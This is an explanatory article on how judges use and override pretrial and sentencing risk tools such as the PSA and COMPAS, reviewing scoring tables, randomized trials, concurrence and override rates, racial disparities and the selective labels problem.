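# Human override and audit trails for AI tools used in bail and sentencing decisions

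## What are these tools, and how do they enter a bail or sentencing decision?

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a checklist, formula or statistical model that uses facts about a defendant to estimate the likelihood of a future event, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges in the United States see the results mainly when deciding whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and when sentencing a convicted person. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about two thirds of the counties reported using such a tool before trial.

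The result often reaches the court with a recommendation to release, supervise or detain, but the judge makes the decision. Proposals for this arrangement include two safeguards, which are not always present in practice. An override is a decision by the judge that differs from the recommendation, upward if harsher and downward if more lenient. Ideally, the judge gives written reasons that another person can check against the evidence and the law. An audit trail is a time-stamped, tamper-evident record from which an outsider can reconstruct the tool's inputs and outputs, who saw the outputs and what the judge decided. Whether either safeguard keeps judges from following a tool without checking it is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what a score is and how it reaches the judge.

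### What the judge decides, and how fast

At a bail hearing, a judge or magistrate decides whether the arrested person goes free until trial, and on what terms. The terms may include a sum of money, regular check-ins with a pretrial officer, electronic monitoring or an order to stay away from the alleged victim. In some places the only choice is to release or detain. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Structured Decision-Making* notes that the judge may have many conditions to choose from where a county has the staff to supervise people.

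Bail hearings can take less than a minute. The Texas Tribune's *In Dallas County, bail is set in secret* (2018) describes a magistrate taking about twenty seconds to set bail of $500 for a homeless, unemployed arrestee accused of shoplifting. According to the Texas Observer, videos from a lawsuit over Dallas bail practice show hearings that routinely took less than fifteen seconds. Dallas may be an extreme case. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that they typically ran 4 to 6 minutes. After Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, hearings at which prosecutors sought detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county. Before the reform, when Cook County judges cited anything specific about a defendant, they most often cited the risk score or the person's parole or probation status.

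Judges' lack of time is a large part of the case for these tools. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that a judge with a few minutes and a stack of documents will estimate risk anyway, and that a published formula does it more consistently and openly than an unaided judge. But a judge with so little time also has very little chance to check the formula's result.

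Judges have more information at sentencing than at a bail hearing. The judge chooses between probation and prison, sets the length and conditions of the sentence, and has to consider deserved punishment as well as the chance of another crime. A presentence report, usually written by a probation officer, describes the defendant's background. Risk scores have become increasingly common in these reports, according to *State v. Loomis* (2017), a Harvard Law Review comment on the leading American case about such scores.

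### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is the easiest pretrial tool to follow because its scoring is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and the point tables appear in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts using the tool. The PSA has nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It uses different subsets of these factors to separately predict failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense.

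The initiative's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) limits staff to administrative records and excludes anything the person says in an interview. Much of the manual deals with messy records. If staff cannot tell whether an out-of-state entry is a pending charge, they leave it out. If they cannot tell whether an old conviction was a felony, they generally count it as a misdemeanor. Two violent convictions from a single incident count as two. A missed court date counts even if the court later dismissed the case.

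Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year, and nothing else on his record. He collects these points:

| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | not used | 2 | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
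| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result in the report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

The last row comes from conversion tables. A total of three or four points for failure to appear becomes a score of 4, and a total of seven or eight points for new arrest becomes a score of 5. For violence, the court sees only a yes-or-no flag.

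Small differences in the record would change these results. If the man had turned 23 before the arrest, he would lose two points and his new-arrest score would drop to 4. If the pending charge came from another state and the clerk could not determine its status, the new-arrest score would fall to 3. If the current charge were robbery instead of shoplifting, the violence flag would come on, but the first two scores would not change because neither uses the current charge.

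A second, locally written table converts the scores into a recommendation. In a matrix from the City of New Orleans, a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest put a defendant at Risk Level 4 out of 5, and staff look up the recommended supervision for that level. A violence flag adds one level, so the robbery version of our defendant is at Level 5. Leaving out the unclear out-of-state charge puts the shoplifter at Level 3. On an Arizona Judicial Branch form, a violence flag or a charge of robbery or another listed offense leads to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases the person, regardless of the other two scores.

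Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains why such exceptions exist. Someone with a clean record who is charged with a first-degree violent crime will score very low on the PSA, and the grid alone might suggest release with hardly any conditions. The guide also keeps detention out of the matrix. The law determines who is eligible for detention, and the judge uses the matrix only after deciding on release.

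An officer then reports to the court. The initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, to avoid arithmetic errors, and require every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors along with the three scores. Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* scores the factors, applies the local matrix and prepares the report. In some systems the officer may change the score or recommendation before the judge sees it, which is called an upstream override. When researchers count how often judges agree with a tool, they may therefore be counting cases where the judge agreed with the officer instead.

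A judge may have only a bench card to work from. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) calls its release matrix "an additional tool to inform decisions", to be considered alongside the circumstances of the arrest. Judges usually also have access to the arresting officer's report, information about the defendant's family and work ties, and the arguments of both sides, but they may not be able to absorb it all in a hearing of a few minutes.

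### COMPAS

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best known of these tools, largely because of the Wisconsin case and a long public argument over racial bias. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed it in 1998. It uses the criminal file and an interview to assess risk as well as needs such as housing and substance abuse. The report shows pretrial, general and violent recidivism risk in a bar chart, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

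The numbers COMPAS reports are ranks. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software compares a person's raw score with the scores of a norm group, a reference population that the agency selects, and reports which tenth of the group it falls in. A 4 means that about 30 percent of the norm group look less risky and 60 percent look more risky. The number is not a probability, so a 4 does not mean a 40 percent chance of a new crime. The guide also notes that if the norm group consists of very violent offenders, a low number need not mean a low risk of violence.

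The raw score is where publication stops. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the company's formula for violent recidivism, which amounts to this:

score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term, and the company does not publish the values. Rudin and her coauthors tried to recover part of the formula from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. If age entered in the simple way the formula shows, the lowest scores at each age should lie along a straight line, but they did not. On the general scale, each added year seemed to lower the score by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. The researchers could not confirm their reconstruction, and their point was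 that only the company can.

The number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. Rudin and her coauthors count 137 questionnaire variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different critical study, equivant says that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that the great majority of the 137 items measure needs. The two accounts are closer than they appear, since the company's own guide lists 25 items behind the general recidivism scale and 28 behind the violent one, and the six inputs are probably summary scales, each built from several answers. Still, nobody outside the company can recalculate a COMPAS score, whereas a defense lawyer with the PSA tables and a client's record can redo the PSA sum in five minutes.

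Neither tool is AI in the sense most readers now have in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most deployed risk tools are old-fashioned statistical formulas. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Their review found only one working system that used machine learning, a decision aid at Pennsylvania's parole board that combined many decision trees. One likely reason machine learning is rare is that the inputs are few and simple (age, record, pending charges), so a more powerful method can add little. D'Andrea and Christian (2025), in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, report that Canada's criminal justice system was not using any AI-enabled risk tools.

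### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually grade these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who went on to fail (by missing court, say) had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues gathered 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools ranked such a pair correctly about two times in three.

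Desmarais and her coauthors call this performance "good to excellent", while Northpointe's guide describes values of 0.65 to 0.69 as "modest to moderate". These labels are conventions that a reader can safely ignore. The tools sort people much better than chance but still get a great many individuals wrong.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so it would not change if the tool halved every probability it reported. A judge would also want to know whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent chance of rearrest are in fact rearrested. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This matters when a jurisdiction adopts a tool developed elsewhere. In the places where researchers built and tested the PSA, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent, but the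 Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research guide warns that a county adopting the tool will not know what a 1 means locally until it has collected its own data.

Rare outcomes are harder to predict usefully. According to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, typically 1 to 3 percent or less of released defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. A tool that never predicted violence would therefore be useless, even though it would be right at least 97 percent of the time. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released people, 20 are later arrested for violence. A tool flags 10 of them, along with 147 of the other 980. Its flag has an AUC of about 0.68, well within the published range for pretrial tools, yet 147 of the 157 people flagged, or about 94 percent, are not arrested for violence.

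### The cut-off is a choice of values

Someone has to decide where "high risk" begins, and data can't settle that choice. In the example, a lower cut-off would correctly flag more of the 20 but also wrongly flag more of the 980. A higher one would flag fewer of both. The right cut-off depends on how many people one is willing to restrict needlessly to prevent one violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative question, not an empirical one, and ask whether a 20 percent or a 35 percent risk should count as high, and whether violent crimes deserve a lower threshold.

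The published tables reflect many decisions by developers about how to label scores. The PSA's violence flag is triggered at 4 on a six-step scale. In COMPAS, a 5 for general recidivism is "medium", but a 5 for substance abuse is "highly probable". The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argues that developers have no law to guide them in making choices like these, which bear on accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment.

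How to word a score is also a choice. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that once supported the tools, complains in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) that the tools label people "risky" even when their odds of success are high. *Promoting Success*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, now advises counties to express scores as a likelihood of success.

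County officials decide which recommendation goes in each box of the local matrix, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties. A recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a county policy, and a judge who overrides it may disagree with either one. She may think the prediction is wrong about this defendant, or she may accept the prediction but think the county's policy is too strict or too lenient for people like him. A record that the judge "departed from the recommendation" doesn't show which reason she had.

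### Two ways of going wrong, and when a tool counts

Automation bias occurs when a person relies on a tool's output instead of checking, and makes an error as a result. The person may act on wrong advice, as a judge would who imposed electronic monitoring on our shoplifter because the tool counted a charge as pending when a court had dismissed it months before. The person may also miss something the tool did not flag. For example, the PSA has no factor for a threat made last week against a former partner, and a judge who sees low scores may not ask about one. A judge who reads the file, tests the score against it and then agrees with the recommendation has done the job properly, without automation bias.

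The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the output when it is right. This is a practical concern because judges frequently ignore pretrial recommendations, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024). An override on its own could be a correction or an instance of aversion.

These safeguards should cover every outcome-relevant tool, meaning any tool whose output could change whether a person is detained, on what conditions, or for how long. A tool can be outcome-relevant even when a judge signs the order, if a different output could have led to a different order.

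The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* describes how a risk assessment entered one sentencing decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS bar chart showing high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the court to use the scores in setting the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

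Loomis challenged the use of the score, and the trial judge replied that it had only corroborated his other findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court let the sentence stand because independent factors supported it, but held that a risk score may not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. That test is much narrower than outcome relevance. A score can change a sentence without being the determinative factor, and the only evidence that this one had not was the judge's own later statement. COMPAS was outcome-relevant in this case even if the judge was right that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. A generative tool, which writes text instead of computing a score, is also outcome-relevant if its summary of a case could lead a judge to a different order.

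## Do judges defer to the tools?

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score, but nobody could check this. To learn whether a tool changes decisions, researchers have to see how a court treats similar defendants without the tool. The concurrence rate, which is how often judges' decisions match the tool's recommendation, is much easier to measure. But it could be high even in a court where nobody opens the tool's report, because a judge and a formula that start from the same criminal record will often reach the same answer independently.

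### Two trials that hid the tool in half the cases

The first randomized trial of a computed risk score with working judges ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only for even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family or record. The researchers looked at whether the judge set cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return that costs nothing up front.

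Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 69.9 percent without it, so the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed recommendations they had seen 70 percent of the time, but in the trial's table that is the rate of agreement with recommendations they had not seen.

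Much of the 70 percent agreement could arise by chance. The tool recommended a signature bond in about 64 percent of cases, and the judge granted one in about 75 percent. Independent decisions made at those rates would match about 57 percent of the time.

The printout did not make the court harsher or more lenient overall. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, so the tool seems to have changed who had to post cash without changing how many people did. This explains how Imai and colleagues could find "little overall impact" on decisions even though agreement with the tool rose. The share of women who received signature bonds was 79 percent without the printout and 84 percent with it, while the share of men was 74 percent without it and 72 percent with it. The researchers treat this difference by sex as only suggestive, since the trial included few women.

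*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for the whole trial and reports a modest but statistically significant average shift toward the recommendations. The effect was larger for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 58 percent received a signature bond when the tool was hidden and 45 percent when it was visible. Nearly all of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. The 22-year-old shoplifter in the earlier example scored 5 only because the clerk counted a pending charge.

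Outcomes were similar with and without the tool. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with it and 27 percent without it, and Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in the judge's error rates. These results don't show that the judge ignored the tool. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, and they estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If they are right, the tool could have changed many more decisions without a visible change in outcomes.

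*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The conditions should have favored deference. Judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. They had the charges, an officer's account of a paragraph or two, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a random share of defendants, the PSA. The table compares the two trials. The Utah agreement rates are calculated from the published shares of disagreement.

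| Share of all cases | Dane County, tool hidden | Dane County, tool shown | Utah, tool hidden | Utah, tool shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Judges in the two courts departed from the same tool's recommendations in opposite directions. In Dane County, when the judge had the tool's printout, the judge granted a signature bond in nearly half of the cases where the tool recommended cash bail. Utah judges set cash bail in about 72 percent of the cases where the tool recommended release without it. Yet showing judges the tool raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. Comparing only the concurrence rates, 75 percent in Dane County and 48 percent in Utah, would therefore have exaggerated the difference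 in how much judges relied on the tool.

A judge who sees the printout in some cases might apply the tool's logic in the others, which would make the measured influence too small. Imai and his coauthors considered this possibility in Dane County and report evidence against it. The trials also measure the tool's effect on the whole courtroom, not only on the judge. In Dane County the prosecutor and defense lawyer saw the printout whenever the judge did, so some of the six points may reflect changes in what the lawyers asked for.

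### Why so much agreement happens anyway

Judges' own decisions can look much like the output of a formula. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate they fitted decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the defendant's record. They excluded 2 to 33 percent of each magistrate's cases because no good tree could account for them. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in about 83 percent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also do well.

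The facts that mattered to nearly every magistrate were the defendant's age, the number of earlier warrants and certain types of crime. Pretrial tools use much the same facts. The researchers do not discuss how often magistrates agree with risk scores, but their findings imply that a magistrate who never opened a risk report would often agree with it.

How often decisions concur with a tool's recommendation would depend on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A county's concurrence rate could therefore rise or fall simply because its roster of magistrates changed.

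### New York City: disagreement that depends on the charge

The largest recent count comes from *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), which examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores people from 0 to 25 on their likelihood of attending every court date. It then recommends release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no bail or supervision), recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. It recommended release in 88 percent of cases.

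| Top charge | Tool recommended release: judge released | Tool recommended against it: judge set conditions or detained |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges who overrode the tool overwhelmingly chose stricter conditions than it recommended. When it recommended release for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time and ordered supervised release 29 percent of the time. They followed only 11 percent of release recommendations when the violent felony was a firearm or other weapons charge. Among people charged with a violent felony who had a perfect score of 25, judges released only 39 percent on recognizance, although the tool's latest validation found that 96 percent of people with that score attended every court date.

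The 96 percent in the table probably doesn't reflect deference to harsh recommendations, or at least can't establish it. Judges released only a quarter of all violent felony defendants on recognizance, so a judge who had never seen the tool would also match most recommendations against release. Across their whole dataset, Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the assessment, and they note that both agreement and disagreement with it may be largely coincidental.

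Data from the Bronx give some support to that reading. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of recommendations to release, compared with 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they followed only 67 percent of recommendations against release, while judges in the other boroughs followed at least 91 percent. One would expect this pattern if Bronx judges were simply more willing to release people charged with nonviolent felonies.

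New York judges may also be considering something the tool does not predict. The tool predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. State law ties the bail decision to securing that return and does not allow bail for a perceived danger to the public, though it also lists many factors that a judge must consider. A judge worried about a gun charge may accept that the defendant will return and still be unwilling to release him. That judge would be objecting to the state's bail policy, and a more accurate tool would not resolve the objection.

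### Influence tends to fade

New York City judges followed 54 percent of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases in 2021 and 50 percent in 2023. In Queens, the rate fell from 50 to 40 percent. If judges were increasingly deferring to the tool, these rates should have risen.

Virginia introduced its sentencing tool in 2003 to help judges find low-risk people convicted of felonies who could be diverted from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac published the main study of its effects in 2024. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, summarizes their findings. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient toward young defendants even though their age raised their scores, and they used the scores less over time. The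 public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected did not appear.

That leniency greatly affected young people in Virginia, who would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool consistently, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023). The judges' departures therefore prevented one of the tool's likely harms, but also some of its intended benefits.

The tools' effect also fades in pretrial decisions. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) reviews several quasi-experimental studies, which compare courts or periods without random assignment, and concludes that pretrial tools often have a negligible effect on jail populations. Where the tools do reduce jail populations, the effect shrinks, sometimes within months. It isn't clear why. Judges may return to old habits after training ends, or they may learn from experience that the scores add little to what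 they already know. The second explanation is at least plausible, because the Dane County score hardly separated people who missed court from people who did not.

### Overrides and race

If judges override a tool more often for one racial group, outcomes can be unequal even when the tool's recommendations are nearly identical across groups. Among people charged with violent felonies, New York City's tool recommended release for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic people and 77 percent of white people. When the tool recommended release, judges released 43 percent of the white defendants, 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of the Black defendants. They set bail for 29, 39 and 44 percent respectively. The rest, a little under a third of each group, received supervised release.

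Part of the gap reflects other differences among the defendants. After Goh and her coauthors adjusted for charge category, criminal history, housing, borough and other factors, Black defendants in these violent felony cases were 9 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released on recognizance, compared with 17 before the adjustment. They argue that judges count some facts twice. The tool already lowers a person's score for old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, and judges then hold the same facts against people it still recommends for release. Black defendants more often have these facts in their files, so the double counting widens the gap.

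The remaining 9 points are harder to interpret. The researchers had only broad charge categories, one of which combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping, and they did not know what the prosecutor had asked for, so details missing from the data could explain some of the gap. But charge severity alone cannot explain it, because the comparison was already limited to violent felonies and adjusted for the class and type of charge.

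Kentucky and Virginia show similar patterns. Pruss describes a 2019 study by Alex Albright of a pretrial tool that Kentucky had adopted as a bail reform. Judges rejected lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not ultimately rise. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges there departed from the tool toward leniency based on age, marital status and employment. They suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the racial difference.

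Unlike the studies of the other places, the Dane County trial found that the tool neither widened nor narrowed racial differences in the judge's decisions. This difference between places matters when monitoring overrides, because a county's overall concurrence rate would be the same whether judges spread their upward overrides evenly or concentrated them on Black defendants.

### What judges and officers say about the scores

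Pennsylvania spent ten years producing a sentencing tool that its judges hardly use. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials, including 15 criminal court judges from five counties, about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in 2020. The judges called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had already found in its own data that the tool had no effect on sentences. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. But she expects that those who did knew more about such tools than most, so judges in general probably know even less about the tool than her sample suggests.

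Pruss blames three features of the organization around the instrument more than distrust of algorithms: counties had different customs about ordering presentence reports, the commission had cut the tool back after years of criticism, and judges were poorly informed about it. Even strong supporters of risk assessment had little good to say about this instrument. An early version would have shown the judge a defendant's exact place in the distribution of risk. The final version shows only a small text box, which reads "Additional Information" if the person is either low or high risk, without indicating which, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a hint to order a presentence report.

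This makes Pennsylvania weak evidence on whether judges defer to scores, since the judges never saw one. It is better evidence that a legislature can require a tool, and officials can maintain it for years, without any judge taking it into account. Auditors who checked only whether the tool had run in each case would not detect this problem.

In other courts, the resistance has been more deliberate. In fieldwork cited by Pruss, Angèle Christin found that some prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial tool felt it could limit their discretion and let others monitor their performance, so they dragged their feet. Virginia judges interviewed about risk assessment differed widely in their opinions of it, how well they understood it and how they used it.

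Judges may use a recommendation mainly to settle a doubt. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanor cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defense wanted a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." If this hearing is typical, the tool changes decisions when the arguments are nearly balanced. That would fit the trials, in which about one case in seventeen moved toward the recommendation.

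However, the quotation does not prove that the tool decided the case. A judge who has already made up her mind may mention a score because it sounds objective and protects her if the defendant is arrested again. A transcript may not show whether the score persuaded her or was only added to support the ruling. A judge can also be influenced by a score and never mention it.

Recommendations can also change before they reach the judge. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial officers may formally override a recommendation if they give the court a written justification. Many told her they also adjust the process informally. One input is whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the income, because he thought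 the question was about how people structured their time. Another officer might score the same defendant as unemployed, and the report to the judge would not show that anyone had made a choice.

A missing score can also affect the decision. Virginia's pretrial tool requires an interview in jail. A public defender told Riley that the court holds it against clients when a report lists them as not cooperating. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported a refusal to avoid arranging the interview. A study that counted only cases with scores would miss this influence.

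### Does this evidence rule out automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They cite the small effects in the Dane County trial, the high rate of overrides in several studies and the declining influence of the Virginia tool. Laboratory evidence is similar. In one experiment they review, participants who received algorithmic advice about defendants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. Pruss criticizes many studies for assuming, "with no empirical basis", that officials rely on these tools uncritically.

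Legal scholars still worry that judges will defer to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should ease this concern, and they cite a 2024 article by Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich on automation bias in public administration as an example of it. Research on automation in other fields gives the concern some basis, since workload affects how people respond to a decision aid, and few judges have a heavier workload than those who set bail. But judges in the Utah trial rejected most of the tool's release recommendations even though they had thin files and no hearing, which counts against a simple version of this argument.

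The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The field studies show that judges do not generally let the tool decide for them. Automation bias is a narrower problem that arises only where the tool is wrong or silent. A concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation, does not isolate this bias because it combines those cases with all the others.

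A judge's concurrence rate, the share of cases in which she follows the tool's recommendation, does not show whether she checks those recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release in 100 cases. In 50 of them the charge is serious, and the judge sets bail without looking at the recommendation. In the other 50 she signs whatever the tool recommends, including six recommendations that are wrong because a clerk misread the record. Her concurrence rate is 50 percent, but she has caught none of the six errors. A colleague who hears the same 100 cases reads every file, corrects the six errors and agrees with the other 94 recommendations. His concurrence rate is 94 percent, though he has no automation bias.

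The Dane County trial is better evidence than a concurrence rate because it shows how much the printout changed the judge's decisions, but it could still miss deference to a small number of faulty recommendations. If 2 percent of recommendations rested on a bad record and the judge accepted every one, the rate of agreement would rise by at most two points, which could be part of the 5.6 points that the trial found. The judge's error rate would also rise by at most two points, which is hard to detect in 1,891 cases. The trial therefore makes widespread blind deference in that court very unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge noticed mistakes in the printout. To measure that, researchers would need cases in which they knew the output was wrong, and would have to count how often judges caught the error.

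Comparing judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations can also miss errors of omission. If low PSA scores lead a judge not to ask about recent threats, the comparison won't reveal the error, because her decision matches the recommendation.

There is little evidence so far that judges generally defer to simple pretrial scores, and whether they let errors in the scores go unchecked is mostly untested. Which of these problems a court should worry about depends on how often its tool is wrong in ways a judge could discover. A pretrial manager told Riley that the state let each jurisdiction fill in the software fields however made most sense to it. A county in that position has more to worry about than one with clean records and a published formula.

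It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to other tools and settings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the good studies cover a few tools in a few settings, nearly all American. Both randomized trials tested the PSA, which gives the judge a short report with nine visible inputs and a recommendation that experienced judges evidently feel free to reject. Judges might trust a much more accurate tool more, and might then find its rarer mistakes harder to notice. Judges who had trained with such a tool from the start might also have no earlier habit of deciding without it to return to. Existing studies cannot settle either possibility, because hardly any court has yet used such a tool.

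## When judges override, are they right?

An override rate shows how often a judge disagreed with the tool, but not who was right. In a hypothetical example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Judge A overrides 300 of the 1,000 and Judge B overrides 60.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
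| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 260 (29%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of overrides that were right | 13% | 67% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 320 | 80 |

Both judges catch 40 percent of the tool's errors. A court that followed the tool every time would make 100 wrong decisions. Judge B makes fewer than that, and Judge A makes more than three times as many. Judge A has some ability to spot bad recommendations, since 300 overrides chosen at random would catch only about 30 errors, but she overrides so many sound recommendations that she does more harm than good. A judge with a low override rate can also do worse than the tool. If a third judge overrode 60 recommendations, all of them sound, she would make 160 wrong decisions.

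Nobody can fill in this table for a real judge, for two reasons. First, a single outcome can't prove a recommendation wrong. If a tool recommends release for someone with a 10 percent chance of missing court and he misses it, the recommendation may still have been sensible, so researchers have to compare failure rates over many cases. Second, many of the outcomes they need do not exist.

### The outcomes nobody sees

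When a judge releases a defendant the tool recommended detaining, court records later show whether the defendant returned to court and whether police arrested him again. If the judge detains a defendant the tool recommended releasing, nobody learns what he would have done. This is called the selective labels problem because the judge's own decision determines which cases get a "label", or recorded outcome.

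Ignoring the problem can make overrides look worse than they are. In a 2024 article for Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services*, Kristin Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 cases from a large southeastern county that used the PSA. Pretrial officers recommended detention in 78 percent of the cases, but judges detained only 39 percent of the defendants. Among released defendants whose cases had finished, 7.1 percent were arrested again when the judge had followed the recommendation, compared with 17.1 percent when the judge had not.

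But the officers had wanted to detain everyone whom judges released against a recommendation, so the gap may show only that the officers could tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Once the researchers accounted for PSA scores, age and other factors, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the 352 people whom judges detained against a recommendation to release, so it cannot show whether harsh overrides were right.

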